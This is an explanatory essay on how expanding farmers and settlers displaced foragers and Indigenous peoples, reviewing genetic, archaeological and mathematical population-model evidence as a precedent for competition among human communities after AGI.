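# Historical displacement of slower-growing societies by expanding farmers and settlers, and what it suggests about competition after AGI

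## What displacement means and which cases are used as evidence

Several times since the invention of farming, one society has spread into land where other peoples already lived and ended up with most of it. Farmers did this in Europe, starting about 8,600 years ago. Bantu speakers did it across most of the southern half of Africa, and European settlers did it in North America, Australia and New Zealand within the last four centuries. Some people who write about the long-run future see these events as a possible precedent for what might happen after artificial general intelligence.

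Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. Guive Assadi uses the term this way in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and takes the rise of farming as one of his precedents. Writers who hope for a good outcome often picture a world of many communities, each living by its own rules. The philosopher Robert Nozick described an early version of this world. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes the related argument that people concerned with the far future have underestimated ordinary liberal institutions as a way of managing it.

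Communities differ in how much they want to grow. Some might want large families or new territory, while others might be content with what they have. If all of them are free to live as they like, will the fastest-growing ones end up with nearly everything, and is there historical evidence that they will?

### The three cases

In *The day of the farmer*, the science blogger Razib Khan presents the three cases together as support for the archaeologist Peter Bellwood's thesis that the first peoples to farm multiplied quickly and largely replaced those who did not. The cases differ considerably in date, speed and outcome.

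Before farming, everyone in Europe was a forager, or hunter-gatherer, living by hunting, fishing and gathering. Farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, began to arrive about 8,600 years ago, according to Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*. One stream followed the Danube, the Rhine and other river valleys north-west, while another followed the Mediterranean coasts to Iberia. The change was gradual. For more than 3,000 years the two populations were in contact somewhere between the Balkans and Denmark, and in some places they coexisted for thousands of years. Eventually the foragers' way of life disappeared from the continent, and the remaining farmers were descended mostly from the newcomers.

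The second case began in the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon, where people spoke early forms of the Bantu languages, a group that now includes Swahili and Zulu. These people later spread east and south, but the starting date is uncertain. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* (Breton, Barham and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 5,000 to 4,000 years ago, while *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) extends the range back to 6,000 years ago. The most recent study, *Revisiting the African mtDNA landscape through complete mitochondrial genomes* (2026), uses DNA that passes from mother to child. It dates the first growth among western Bantu speakers to about 6,000 years ago, roughly a thousand years before the date linguists favour, but this estimate depends heavily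 on an assumed mutation rate.

*Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* estimates that some of the migrants crossed the Central African rainforest around 4,400 years ago. Their descendants reached eastern and then southern Africa between about 3,000 and 1,000 years ago. Today people speak more than 500 Bantu languages across some 9 million square kilometres. Fortes-Lima and colleagues count about 350 million speakers, while the rainforest study counts 240 million. Small, scattered groups of foragers and their descendants survive in the same part of Africa.

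The third case is European settlement overseas, mainly from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. It is an example of settler colonialism, in which colonisers take land and stay, rather than coming mainly to rule or trade. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared each tribe's earliest documented lands in the contiguous United States with its lands today. Indigenous land had shrunk by 98.9 percent on a measure that allows for several tribes using the same area, and by 93.9 percent on one that does not. About 42 percent of the tribes in the historical record now have no land that a state or the federal government recognises as theirs.

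Many of the peoples who lost land to settlers were farmers themselves, including the maize-growing Iroquoian nations, so this case is a less clear contrast between farmers and foragers than the first two. Khan instead distinguishes populations by how intensively they farmed. He writes that Europeans pushed aside populations without intensive farming fairly easily, whereas in Mesoamerica, which had dense, long-established farming societies, the result was a mixed population. This is only a sketch in a blog post, but it suggests that the outcome depended on who already lived there and how many of them there were.

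### What counts as displacement

In all three cases, displacement means that a society loses most of its land or population share to another society. A society of constant size could therefore be displaced, in principle, just because a neighboring society grew. In the historical cases, the older society also lost people, each in one of four ways.

Death is the plainest form of displacement. Violence, hunger or disease kills people faster than births replace them. In flight, people leave by choice or soldiers march them off. Farrell and colleagues found that the forced moves of American tribes covered a median of 131 kilometres, and the longest covered 2,774. In absorption, members of the shrinking society marry into the growing one and their children grow up as part of it. In conversion, a community stays where it is and adopts the newcomers' way of life, until its descendants belong to the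 newcomers' society in everything but ancestry.

Most writers name some of these routes and leave out others. Assadi describes foragers who migrate, die or adopt farming, but doesn't mention marriage. Breton and colleagues describe African foragers whom the incoming farmers "replaced, dispersed, or assimilated". The historian Patrick Wolfe, whose work Kauanui (2016) discusses in *A Structure, Not an Event*, argued that settler colonialism aims to eliminate the native "as native", and that killing, removal and assimilation can all serve that end. Kauanui warns about the word "elimination", because Indigenous peoples who lost most of their land still exist, many with their own governments. Local historians in New England once declared whole peoples extinct while members of those peoples were living in the same towns.

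The routes matter for the question about competition after AGI because they have very different consequences for the people involved but can leave similar traces. A grain field on an old hunting ground might belong to the people who killed the hunters or to the hunters' grandchildren.

Researchers on early farming distinguish two main ways a practice can spread: demic diffusion, in which the people who follow it multiply and move, and cultural diffusion, in which other people learn it. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, trace the term "demic diffusion" to Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza in 1971. They credit a 1961 paper with applying the idea of cultural diffusion to European farming. Most scholars now allow for some of both, but they do not all draw the boundary in the same place. LaPolice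 and colleagues treat learning and intermarriage separately, while *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* counts a forager who marries into a farming village under cultural diffusion. Two studies could therefore report different shares of "cultural" spread for the same events.

People, farming and language can spread together or separately. In an invented example, farmers live at the mouth of a river and foragers live upstream, each group with its own language. If the farmers' grown children move upstream and the foragers leave, all three spread together. If nobody moves, but the foragers trade furs for seed and learn to sow it, only farming spreads. If the foragers keep hunting but trade so much at the farmers' market that their grandchildren speak only the language used there, only the language spreads. If the farmers' children move upstream, find the soil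 too cold for their grain and live by hunting, the people and their language spread without farming.

Farming, language and ancestry do not always spread together. *Farmers and Their Languages*, a 2003 review by Diamond and Bellwood, gives several examples. Some of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples acquired livestock about 2,000 years ago but kept their own languages. Papua New Guineans increasingly use English in government but have hardly any English ancestry. Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, became foragers there. Language and ancestry are also mismatched in some cases from the Bantu expansion. The BaTwa of Zambia speak Bantu languages but have kept part of their forager ancestry, while the Damara of Namibia are genetically similar to Bantu speakers but speak a language from another family. As *Genetic variation reveals large-scale population expansion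 and migration* points out, whole populations can change their language, so a map of languages is only indirect evidence of migration.

### What "faster-growing" can mean

To say that a faster-growing society displaced a slower-growing one is to run together at least three advantages.

One advantage is a higher intrinsic growth rate, the rate at which a population grows when land and food do not limit it. If 100 people live on each bank of the river, and one group grows by 1 percent a year and the other by half a percent, then after 140 years there are about 400 people on the first bank and 200 on the second. But if each bank can feed only 500 people and nobody crosses the water, both groups will eventually reach 500, the faster one sooner. A higher growth rate therefore helps a lot in a race for empty land but much less once the land is full, unless something else lets the faster group expand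 onto the other group's land.

Carrying capacity is the largest population that a given area can support under a given way of life. Khan quotes another blogger, known as Diogenes, who illustrates its effect with an imaginary country divided into ten squares. Farmers hold five squares with ten people in each, and foragers hold the other five with one person in each. Foragers are therefore five of the 55 people, or 9 percent. If the two groups then mix, the foragers contribute less than a tenth of the common ancestry, even though they held half the land and there was no fighting.

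The result depends on the gap in density, which is hard to measure for prehistory. LaPolice and colleagues start their model with foragers at one-twentieth of the farmers' density, a figure taken from earlier work. Tsoupas and colleagues, who fitted simulations to ancient genomes, estimate that the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers', with a likely range of three to seven. (Effective population is a genetic measure of how fast a population loses diversity, and it can differ a lot from a headcount.) In Diogenes's sum, the foragers make up one person in six if the gap is fivefold and one in twenty-one if it is twentyfold. On any of these figures they are a small minority, even without a difference in birth rates.

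The last advantage is greater power to take land from people who want to keep it. A larger population helps, but so do weapons, organisation and disease. Fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for this power.

The usual explanation of the farmers' success, given by Diamond and Bellwood, lists three advantages they had over foragers. Farming fed far more people per area of productive land. Farmers who stayed in one place could store surplus food, which made complex technology, states and professional armies possible. And crowded farming populations carried diseases such as smallpox and measles, to which they had some resistance and foragers had none. The first advantage is a higher carrying capacity, and the other two made farmers better able to take land. A higher intrinsic growth rate is not on the list. It may still have played a part, but most of the usual explanation doesn't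 depend on it.

This matters because the worry about AGI concerns cultures. An expansionist culture is a community whose inherited norms lead it to increase its numbers or territory faster than its neighbours. Children learn these norms from the people who raise them, including when to marry, how many children to want, whether to move on when land gets short, and what one may do to strangers. The past is evidence about what expansionist cultures can do if expanding societies gained land because of such norms, but much weaker evidence if they gained it because of wheat and measles.

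Carrying capacity seems to depend mostly on crops and places. According to Diamond and Bellwood, farming arose independently in at most nine homelands and relied on relatively few wild species, so whether a people started farming early depended greatly on what grew nearby. They also describe Polynesians from a farming society who settled New Zealand's South Island, where the colder climate did not suit their main crop, the sweet potato. Some of these settlers went back to foraging and lost the farmers' advantage, although their ancestry was the same.

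Diogenes also makes an opposing claim, that foragers mostly could not take up farming because they lacked traits that farmers had evolved over thousands of years. Khan leans towards agreeing. The farmers' advantage would then belong to the people themselves, but it would be biological and still not a norm. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Khoisan herders, or with the Navajo, who took up sheepherding between 1650 and 1700. It also fits poorly with Anatolia, where foragers became farmers before farming spread to Europe.

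Germs are even less of a cultural trait than crops, since no society's customs were meant to conquer others through disease. The power to take land was partly cultural. Neighbours could buy or copy guns, but the settlers' way of life included the laws and governments that let them claim other people's territory, and the belief that they were entitled to it. The intrinsic growth rate probably comes closest to a cultural trait, because customs of marriage and child-rearing affect it directly, but food and disease can also change it without any change in what people believe.

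The inference to test is that because faster-growing societies displaced slower-growing ones in the past, open competition among communities after AGI would leave nearly everything to those with the most expansionist cultures.

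## Mathematical models of population growth and territorial spread

The simplest reason to expect the fastest-growing communities to end up with nearly everything is that differences in growth rates compound. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by 1 percent a year, while the rest of the population grows by 0.1 percent. If growth is continuous, the ratio of the small group to everyone else increases by a factor of e^(0.009t) in t years, where 0.009 is the gap between the two growth rates. The small group becomes a majority after about 770 years. After 1,000 years, the ratio has increased by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, from 1 to 999 to about 8 to 1, and the group makes up 89 percent of the population.

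In this example, the initially larger group loses only its share of the population, without anyone dying early, fleeing, marrying out or converting. If the total population started at one million, the slower-growing group went from 999,000 people to 2.7 million, while the faster-growing group went from 1,000 to 22 million.

This result assumes that both growth rates hold steady for forty generations, although regional populations in early farming Europe seem to have boomed and then crashed. It also assumes that there is room for a population that has grown twenty-five-fold, and that nobody moves from one group to the other. The last assumption is easy to overlook because the calculation has no term for it. If a fraction m of the fast-growing group leaves each year and joins the rest, the group's share of the population levels off at 1 − m/0.009. If 0.45 percent leave each year, or about one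 in ten per 25-year generation, the group stops at half the population. If 0.9 percent leave, about one in five per generation, its share never rises, even though its members multiply ten times as fast as everyone else.

### Limits and competition

The standard way to add a limit is the logistic equation, in which N is the size of a population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K its carrying capacity:

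dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracketed term is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, the term shrinks to zero and growth stops.

Two populations that use the same land also crowd each other. The Lotka-Volterra competition equations describe this by giving each population a logistic equation with an extra term for the other. With F for farmers and H for foragers, and with carrying capacities K and L, they are:

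dF/dt = r_f F [1 − (F + βH)/K]

dH/dt = r_h H [1 − (H + αF)/L]

α is the share of one forager's needs that one farmer takes. If α is 1, an extra farmer harms the foragers as much as an extra forager would. If α is 0, the farmers take nothing that the foragers use. Similarly, β is the share of one farmer's needs that one forager takes.

Foragers can survive if a handful of them can increase again after farmers have filled the land. At that point F = K and H is close to zero, so the bracket in the second equation becomes 1 − αK/L. The foragers can increase only if this is positive, which means α must be smaller than L/K.

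A valley that can feed either 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers has the twentyfold gap in density that LaPolice and colleagues used in their model. If each farmer takes 3 percent of what a forager needs, 2,000 farmers use what would feed 60 foragers, leaving enough for about 40. If each takes 5 percent, which equals the ratio of forager to farmer capacity (L/K), nothing is left, and the foragers cannot recover however few they are. So 2,000 farmers may displace the foragers even if each does them little harm, such as by clearing a few fields across a deer path.

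Neither growth rate appears in this condition. If farmers doubled their birth rate, they would fill the valley sooner, but the same number of foragers would be left at the end. The exception is when α and β are both large, so that each population can keep the other out. The winner may then be whichever fills the land first. This exception hardly applies to the valley, where a forager would have to take more than twenty farmers' worth of food to keep farmers out.

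If two communities live in the same way and differ only in birth rate, the equations predict that the faster-growing one gains on the other only until the land is full. In this case α and β are both 1, and K equals L. Suppose each community starts with 100 people, one has twice the intrinsic growth rate of the other, and the land can feed 1,000. When the land is full, the faster-growing group has about 730 people and the slower one about 270. Those numbers then stay the same, because crowding affects both groups equally and they stop growing at the same point.

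This depends on both groups stopping at the same density, which customs can affect. *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic* describes foragers who adjusted their numbers to the food supply. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for example, mothers typically had births three to five years apart. In the equations, a community that stops growing while there is still food to spare has a lower carrying capacity than one that grows until hunger stops it. If their needs are otherwise identical, the second community eventually replaces the first, whatever their growth rates when land is plentiful. The norm that matters most in the long run in these models is therefore a willingness to live in more crowded or poorer conditions than the neighbours.

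Secure boundaries would change the result, because a group that cannot take anything its neighbour lives on has an α of zero. Using simulations fitted to ancient genomes, Tsoupas and colleagues estimated competition between foragers and farmers in central Europe at about 20 percent, with a roughly fivefold gap in population size. If their coefficient can be read as α, it is at the threshold of one-fifth, where foragers dwindle only very slowly. Stronger competition is hard to reconcile with the evidence that foragers lasted so long. *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* had to set competition in central Europe to zero in its simulations, because otherwise the simulated foragers would have died out before the date of the real skeletons.

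### The wave of advance

The competition equations describe a single area, so they don't explain how farming spread across Europe. In the 1970s Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza used a model from population biology to explain this spread, which they called a wave of advance. Farmers at the edge of the settled area have spare land, so their numbers grow quickly. When their children grow up, some of them settle a short distance away in a random direction. Those who move outward find more spare land and have large families in turn, while those who move inward find the land full. As a result, the edge of the settled area advances at a steady speed, even if nobody plans a migration or prefers to move west.

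The equation behind it, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1937 to describe the spread of an advantageous gene, is the logistic equation with a term for movement:

∂N/∂t = D ∂²N/∂x² + rN(1 − N/K)

Here x is position and D is mobility, in square kilometres a year. If each person moves a distance λ in a random direction once every τ years, D equals λ²/4τ. Far from its starting point, the front moves at the speed

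v = 2√(rD)

Carrying capacity does not affect the speed of the spread. Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues point out in *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic* that the speed depends only on what happens at the outer edge. People there are still too few for the limit to affect them. This is nearly the reverse of the result for the valley, where carrying capacity helped decide who survived and the growth rate mostly didn't matter.

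Fisher's formula has a flaw when applied to people, who do not leave home the moment they are born. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, corrected for the years that children spend with their parents. If T is the length of a generation, the speed becomes

v = 2√(rD) / (1 + rT/2)

With a growth rate of 0.032 a year and a mobility of 15.4 square kilometres a year, Fisher's formula gives a speed of about 1.4 kilometres a year. Accounting for a generation of 25 years divides this speed by 1.4, which lowers it to about 1.0 kilometre a year. These values imply a typical move of about 39 kilometres per generation.

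Archaeologists can measure the actual speed of farming's spread by dating the earliest farming sites and plotting the dates against distance. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza did this in 1971 with 53 sites and got about 1 kilometre a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, repeated the exercise with 735 sites and got 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. They tried ten possible starting points in the Near East and measured distance both in a direct line and by routes that allowed for the Mediterranean. To estimate the range of error, they predicted distance from date as well as date from distance. The correlation between the two was above 0.8, so a constant speed is a fair description of Europe as a whole. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

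Pinhasi and colleagues then applied the delayed formula to growth rates of 2.9 to 3.5 percent a year, generations of 29 to 35 years and a range of observed movements, all taken from anthropological records. It predicted a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year. The match is impressive because none of these inputs came from the dates of the sites, but the test is less strict than it looks, since the same inputs without the delay give roughly 0.9 to 1.6, which also overlaps the observed range. Davison and colleagues get 1 kilometre a year with no delay, from a growth rate of 2 percent and a mobility of 12.5. A speed of 1 kilometre a year is therefore compatible with quite different growth rates.

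Foragers could also reach this speed. Davison and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 0.8 kilometres a year for foragers spreading in the Palaeolithic, the period before farming. Foragers probably multiplied more slowly than farmers, but they moved much further, and Fisher's formula gives mobility and growth equal weight.

### How much faster growth helps on a frontier

The formulas suggest that a higher birth rate speeds up a front surprisingly little, which matters to anyone who takes the European case as a warning about expansionist cultures. Under Fisher's formula, speed rises with the square root of the growth rate, so a population has to quadruple its growth rate to double its speed. With the delay, the gain is smaller still, because additional children do not advance the front until they are old enough to leave. If the growth rate in the example above doubles from 3.2 to 6.4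 percent and nothing else changes, the front speeds up from 1.0 to 1.1 kilometres a year. The correction is an approximation and may be unreliable at so high a rate. *Reaction-diffusion waves of advance in the transition to agricultural economics* (1999) includes the terms that Fort and Méndez had first left out.

Geography also stops the exponential growth assumed in the opening calculation. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020) notes that when a front moves outward at constant speed across a plain, the area behind it grows with the square of time. If the density there is uniform, so does the population, and its annual growth rate is 2/t, where t is the number of years since the spread began. That is 2 percent after a century and 0.2 percent after a thousand years, however many children people want. A spreading population can keep growing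 at 1 percent for about two centuries, and after that most of its members live too far from the frontier to settle new land there.

The average speed at which farming spread was steady, but speeds differed widely between regions. Davison and colleagues give 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine, and about 10 on the Mediterranean coasts. With birth rates roughly fixed, Fisher's formula could produce these speeds only if mobility were 16 to 100 times higher than elsewhere. They find that implausible and suggest that people preferred to move along water. In their model, some migrants travel more than 250 kilometres in 15 years, which is also a lot, but possible by river. Farming did not always spread quickly by sea, however. Pinhasi and colleagues are puzzled that it took almost 1,000 years to get from Cyprus to Crete, although people on Cyprus were already sailing regularly.

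Further north, the front slowed. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* maps 902 early farming dates, finds slower progress near the Atlantic coast, and models the slowing as competition for space with the people already there. Aoki's equations include a similar effect. If foragers at full density take up a fraction w of the farmers' room to grow, the farmers' front moves at 2√(r_f D(1 − w)). A w of 0.3 slows it by 16 percent, and a w of 0.75 halves it. This competition stops the farmers only if w reaches 1. Poor soil or a cold climate could also slow them, so a slow front doesn't prove that competition from foragers was strong.

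### Adding conversion

Fisher's equation has only one population in it. As Xiao (2018), in *On a three-component degenerate reaction-diffusion model for the population of farmers*, remarks, it leaves out what happened to the foragers altogether. In 1996 Aoki, Shida and Shigesada published a model with three populations: the original farmers F, the foragers H, and converts C, who are foragers that have taken up farming and their descendants. Xiao and Mori (2019), in *Spreading properties of a three-component reaction-diffusion model for the population of farmers*, set out its equations:

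∂F/∂t = D ∂²F/∂x² + r_f F [1 − (F + C)/K]

∂C/∂t = D ∂²C/∂x² + r_c C [1 − (F + C)/K] + e(F + C)H

∂H/∂t = D ∂²H/∂x² + r_h H (1 − H/L) − e(F + C)H

Both kinds of farmer share one carrying capacity, K. The term e(F + C)H is the rate at which foragers convert to farming, which rises with the number of farmers they can learn from, F + C, and the number of foragers, H. This term is subtracted in the third equation and added in the second.

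Foragers persist alongside farmers in reduced numbers if g = eK/r_h is below 1, and disappear if it is 1 or more. Here eK is each forager's chance per year of converting to farming once farmers have filled the land, and r_h is the yearly growth rate of a small forager population. When g is at least 1, conversion removes foragers at least as fast as births replace them. For example, foragers who could grow by 1 percent a year would disappear if each had at least a 1 percent chance of converting each year.

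Here, unlike in the competition equations, the foragers' own growth rate affects who survives. Foragers who steadily lose members to neighbouring farmers can last if they have enough children. The farmers' birth rate does not affect how many they need.

The front advances at the speed of the original farmers, 2√(D r_f), or that of the converts, 2√(D(r_c + eL)), whichever is larger. Converts gain numbers both by birth and by recruiting foragers, so if the two kinds of farmer have equal birth rates, the converts are faster and lead the advance. Xiao and Mori (2024) proved in *The long-time behavior of solutions of a three-component reaction-diffusion model* that the original farmers then eventually disappear everywhere. Where no foragers are left, this takes so long that the 1996 computer runs ended with many original farmers still in place. When g is below 1 and the original farmers have a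 large enough advantage in births, they lead the front, but only as a small peak of population. Behind the peak, recruits keep the total number of farmers slightly above the carrying capacity, so the original farmers cannot replace themselves, while the converts make up their losses by recruiting foragers.

In these cases farming takes over the continent and the people who brought it leave hardly any descendants. However, the model does not fit Europe. Ancient DNA suggests that the newcomers led the advance there and that foragers survived for a long time. Aoki, one of the model's original designers, acknowledges that none of its four outcomes includes both.

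His revision adds competition between farmers and foragers. If q is the fraction of the foragers' livelihood that a full population of farmers takes, foragers now persist only if q + g is below 1. This single condition replaces the two separate thresholds. In the valley with a twentyfold gap in density, if each farmer takes 3 percent of what a forager needs, q is 0.6, so foragers persist only if conversion, g, is below 0.4.

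The original farmers dominate the front as well only if foragers hinder converts more than they hinder the original farmers. Aoki gives an example in which farmers can live at 15 times the foragers' density. His formulas then put the original farmers at about 75 percent of their capacity, the foragers at 81 percent of theirs, and converts at only 1 percent of the farming capacity. He suggests that foragers who were taking up farming may have encroached on their neighbours' hunting grounds and met with opposition, but he leaves the question open. Aoki seems to include the condition because the mathematical result depends on it, and independent evidence for it would be useful.

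Evidence on the conversion rate is thin too. Aoki discusses Fort's estimate, based on records of Christian missionaries, that each farmer converted between 2.3 and 4.7 foragers per generation. Those records seem to include only successful missions, and missionaries are a poor proxy for Neolithic farmers with no interest in converting anyone.

### What a good fit can establish

In the 1996 model, foragers can disappear only by conversion, since it has no terms for hunger, epidemics or violence. If the conversion rate e is zero, the third equation is an ordinary logistic equation, and foragers remain at full density even on land full of farmers. Someone who fitted this model to the disappearance of Europe's foragers would have to conclude that they converted, while someone who fitted the Lotka-Volterra equations would have to conclude that they were crowded out. Modellers choose the cause when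 they write the equations, and the data then help them estimate its strength.

Evidence from the dated front has the same weakness. Pinhasi and colleagues argued in 2005 that it favours demic diffusion, because no model of cultural diffusion had yet reproduced the observed speed and because ideas ought to travel faster than families. Their example is pottery, which spread faster than early farming had. The argument is reasonable, but it rests partly on which models had been built by then. Davison and colleagues point out that the same equation can describe a random walk of people or of ideas, with r and D standing for different things. Adding conversion to migration does not guarantee the right speed either. According to Xiao, the 1996 model predicts more than 2.8 kilometres a year, and later researchers brought this closer to the observed figure by assuming that farmers stay put until their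 neighbourhood gets crowded. That assumption is plausible, but it also shows how much freedom modellers have in choosing what to assume.

A farming front can also cross land without displacing anyone. Pinhasi and colleagues note that archaeologists have found very few late forager sites in Greece and Italy, so it is uncertain whether much of southern Europe had foragers to displace when farmers arrived. The formula for the front's speed would be the same in either case.

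The models show which conditions would have been sufficient for displacement. Ordinary birth rates and moves of a few dozen kilometres per generation are enough to carry farmers across Europe in the time they took, with no army or plan. When one population is much denser than another, even mild competition is enough to eliminate the sparser one. Such a large change therefore did not require conquest, but the models do not rule conquest out, because it could have produced the same result.

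Determining which conditions held in each region requires other evidence. Silva and Vander Linden (2017), in *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, identify three distinct demographic patterns in 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East, so a single set of values for the whole continent is probably wrong. Long-settled assumptions about what happened behind the front may also need changing. In a model by Fedotov, Moss and Campos (2018), in *The growth of human settlements during the Neolithic, clustering and food crisis*, farming villages exhaust their soil and the population dies away over about 800 years. According to *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, which applies a variant of the Lotka-Volterra equations to regions including Iberia and Denmark, earlier work often overlooked the relative sizes of the two populations,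 their growth rates, and how many people were killed or absorbed through contact. These quantities are needed to distinguish foragers starving from foragers marrying into farming communities.

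## Archaeology of farming settlements: growth, poor health and collapse

In the wave-of-advance model, farmers multiply until the land is full, and their population then stays level. Archaeologists check this for Neolithic Europe against skeletons, settlements and radiocarbon dates. The evidence supports the predicted growth after farming arrived. It fits the stable population less well, because in many regions numbers seem to have fallen within a few centuries.

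### Estimating population without a census

The ages of skeletons in a cemetery can show how fast a population was growing. Suppose that a quarter of people die at ten and everyone else dies at fifty. If the number of births stays constant, a quarter of the skeletons are children's. But if births rise by 1 percent a year, the ten-year-olds who die this year come from a generation about 50 percent larger than that of the fifty-year-olds who die this year. Children then make up a third of the skeletons, although their risk of dying hasn't changed. According to *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*, birth rates affect the ages in a cemetery more than death rates do.

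This method's main weakness is that most prehistoric cemeteries are small. Galeta and Pankowská (2023), in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*, consider a population in which 10 percent of deaths occur between the ages of 5 and 19. By chance alone, a cemetery of 100 skeletons from this population could have anywhere from 4 to 19 percent in that age group.

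Counting the settlements in use in each period is simpler, but it can underestimate population growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, estimate that a farming settlement had two to eight times as many people as a forager one, so counting the two equally makes the growth look too small.

The third method uses radiocarbon dates. A laboratory can estimate when a plant or animal died from the radioactive carbon left in it, but the result is a spread of probable years. Archaeologists add up the spreads for all the dated samples from a region. A peak in the total suggests a period when more people lived there, because more people leave behind more remains from fires and meals.

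However, such a hump measures activity, which can rise for reasons other than population growth. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), which uses 2,083 dates from Colombia, points out that people might also have worked more intensively, had wider exchange networks or used the same sites more often. The dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Converting radiocarbon measurements to calendar years can also create false humps, and archaeologists have dated some periods more thoroughly than others.

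### Higher birth rates

In 2002 the French anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used data from 68 cemeteries, nearly all in Europe, to look for a change in birth rates when farming arrived. He worked out how long before or after the local arrival of farming each cemetery was in use, and calculated the share of people aged 5 to 19 among everyone buried there who had died at 5 or older. He left out younger children because cemeteries usually contain too few of them.

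The share rose from about 16 to 27 percent over roughly 500 years. By his formula, population growth therefore rose from −0.3 to 1.3 percent a year, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. Small cemeteries gave misleadingly high shares, so he based these figures on 36 European cemeteries with at least 50 skeletons of people over the age of five. Only three of the 36 were from before farming, which is very few for comparing foragers with farmers.

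Bocquet-Appel called this change the Neolithic demographic transition. *When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman. For the Levant, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites his much larger estimate, a rise from 4.5 births to 10. He and Naji found the same pattern in 62 North American cemeteries, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of European burial customs.

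The exact growth rates are doubtful. Galeta and Pankowská re-analysed 63 of the original cemeteries, assuming shorter lives and allowing for small samples, and got annual growth rates that averaged 0.61 percentage points lower. A correction of that size would also imply that the forager population shrank by more than half a percent a year, which could not have continued for many centuries. The rise in growth is therefore more credible than the estimated rates before and after it.

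Galeta and Pankowská also mention an objection that the share of young skeletons depends more on death rates than on birth rates. This is a serious concern here because if more children and teenagers died in farming villages, the share would rise without any more births. But more deaths alone would have made the population shrink, and the radiocarbon dates suggest that it grew.

Downey and colleagues compared trends in data from 101 cemeteries and 8,023 radiocarbon dates and found a correlation of more than 0.85. That correlation alone is weak support, because the cemetery measure is supposed to track population growth while the dates track population size, and a population is largest when its growth has just stopped.

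Downey and colleagues attribute the additional births to settled life and a diet richer in carbohydrates, which left women with more spare energy. A nursing mother with spare energy can conceive again sooner. If this is right, birth rates could have risen without anyone wanting a larger family. Customs may still have mattered, since fertility varies considerably among living peoples who get their food in similar ways.

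### Poorer health

Farming also seems to have made many people less healthy. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* lists the likely reasons, including new diseases, contamination by faeces, shorter breastfeeding, a poorer diet and heavier work. In Bocquet-Appel's account, death rates eventually caught up with birth rates and growth stopped.

A way of life can spread even if it is worse for the people who follow it, as long as they leave more surviving children. Suppose a forager mother has 4.5 children on average, and two of them, or 44 percent, grow up to become parents. A farming mother has 6.5, but only 40 percent of them grow up to become parents. That is still 2.6 children, so the farming population grows by 30 percent a generation while the forager population stays the same.

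Among the Agta, a present-day foraging people in the Philippines, disease and death rates were higher in those who had settled down, but birth rates had risen by even more, and mothers who took up farming left more descendants. In the Neolithic, according to Guzman and Weisdorf (2015), this process left farmers more numerous than their forager ancestors once fertility had returned to its original level, but they were worse fed and worked longer hours. By then it would have been hard to return to foraging, which could not have fed so many people.

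Researchers disagree about how widespread the decline in health was. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, researchers in the 1980s found that adults became shorter and had more bone disease in many places where farming began, and later work has largely confirmed this, with some exceptions. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from central and south-east Europe. They concluded that early farmers' growth was impaired and took about 6,000 years to recover. But *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" of changes in the central Mediterranean, where diet, body size and population did not follow a single pattern.

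Short skeletons are also ambiguous evidence of poor health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA and finds that European foragers were genetically tall and the first farmers much shorter. Some farmers may therefore have been short because of their genes, not poor health. Genetic height then rose during the Neolithic, probably because farmers had children with foragers, so part of the recovery in height may have been genetic too.

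Bone damage is more direct evidence of poor health than height is. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) found that these lesions predict signs of immune function in adults, so they do seem to reflect health. But bones take time to react to illness, and a child who dies quickly may leave a healthier-looking skeleton than one who survives for years. Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many places, but height alone makes this look more certain than it is.

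### Booms and busts

In 2013 the archaeologist Stephen Shennan and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to track the population of 12 regions, from southern France to Scotland and Scandinavia. They fitted a steady exponential growth curve to dates from western Europe as a whole, then used it to generate 50,000 artificial sets of dates for each region. This let them see how large a hump or dip could arise by chance or from converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years.

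In ten of the 12 regions, the population rose significantly above the curve when farming arrived and later dropped back. Most regions had signs of at least one decline on the scale of the Black Death, which historians think killed 30 to 60 percent of the population. Farming reached north-west Europe about 1,500 years after it reached central Europe, and a boom and bust followed in both areas, so a single spell of bad weather can't explain both.

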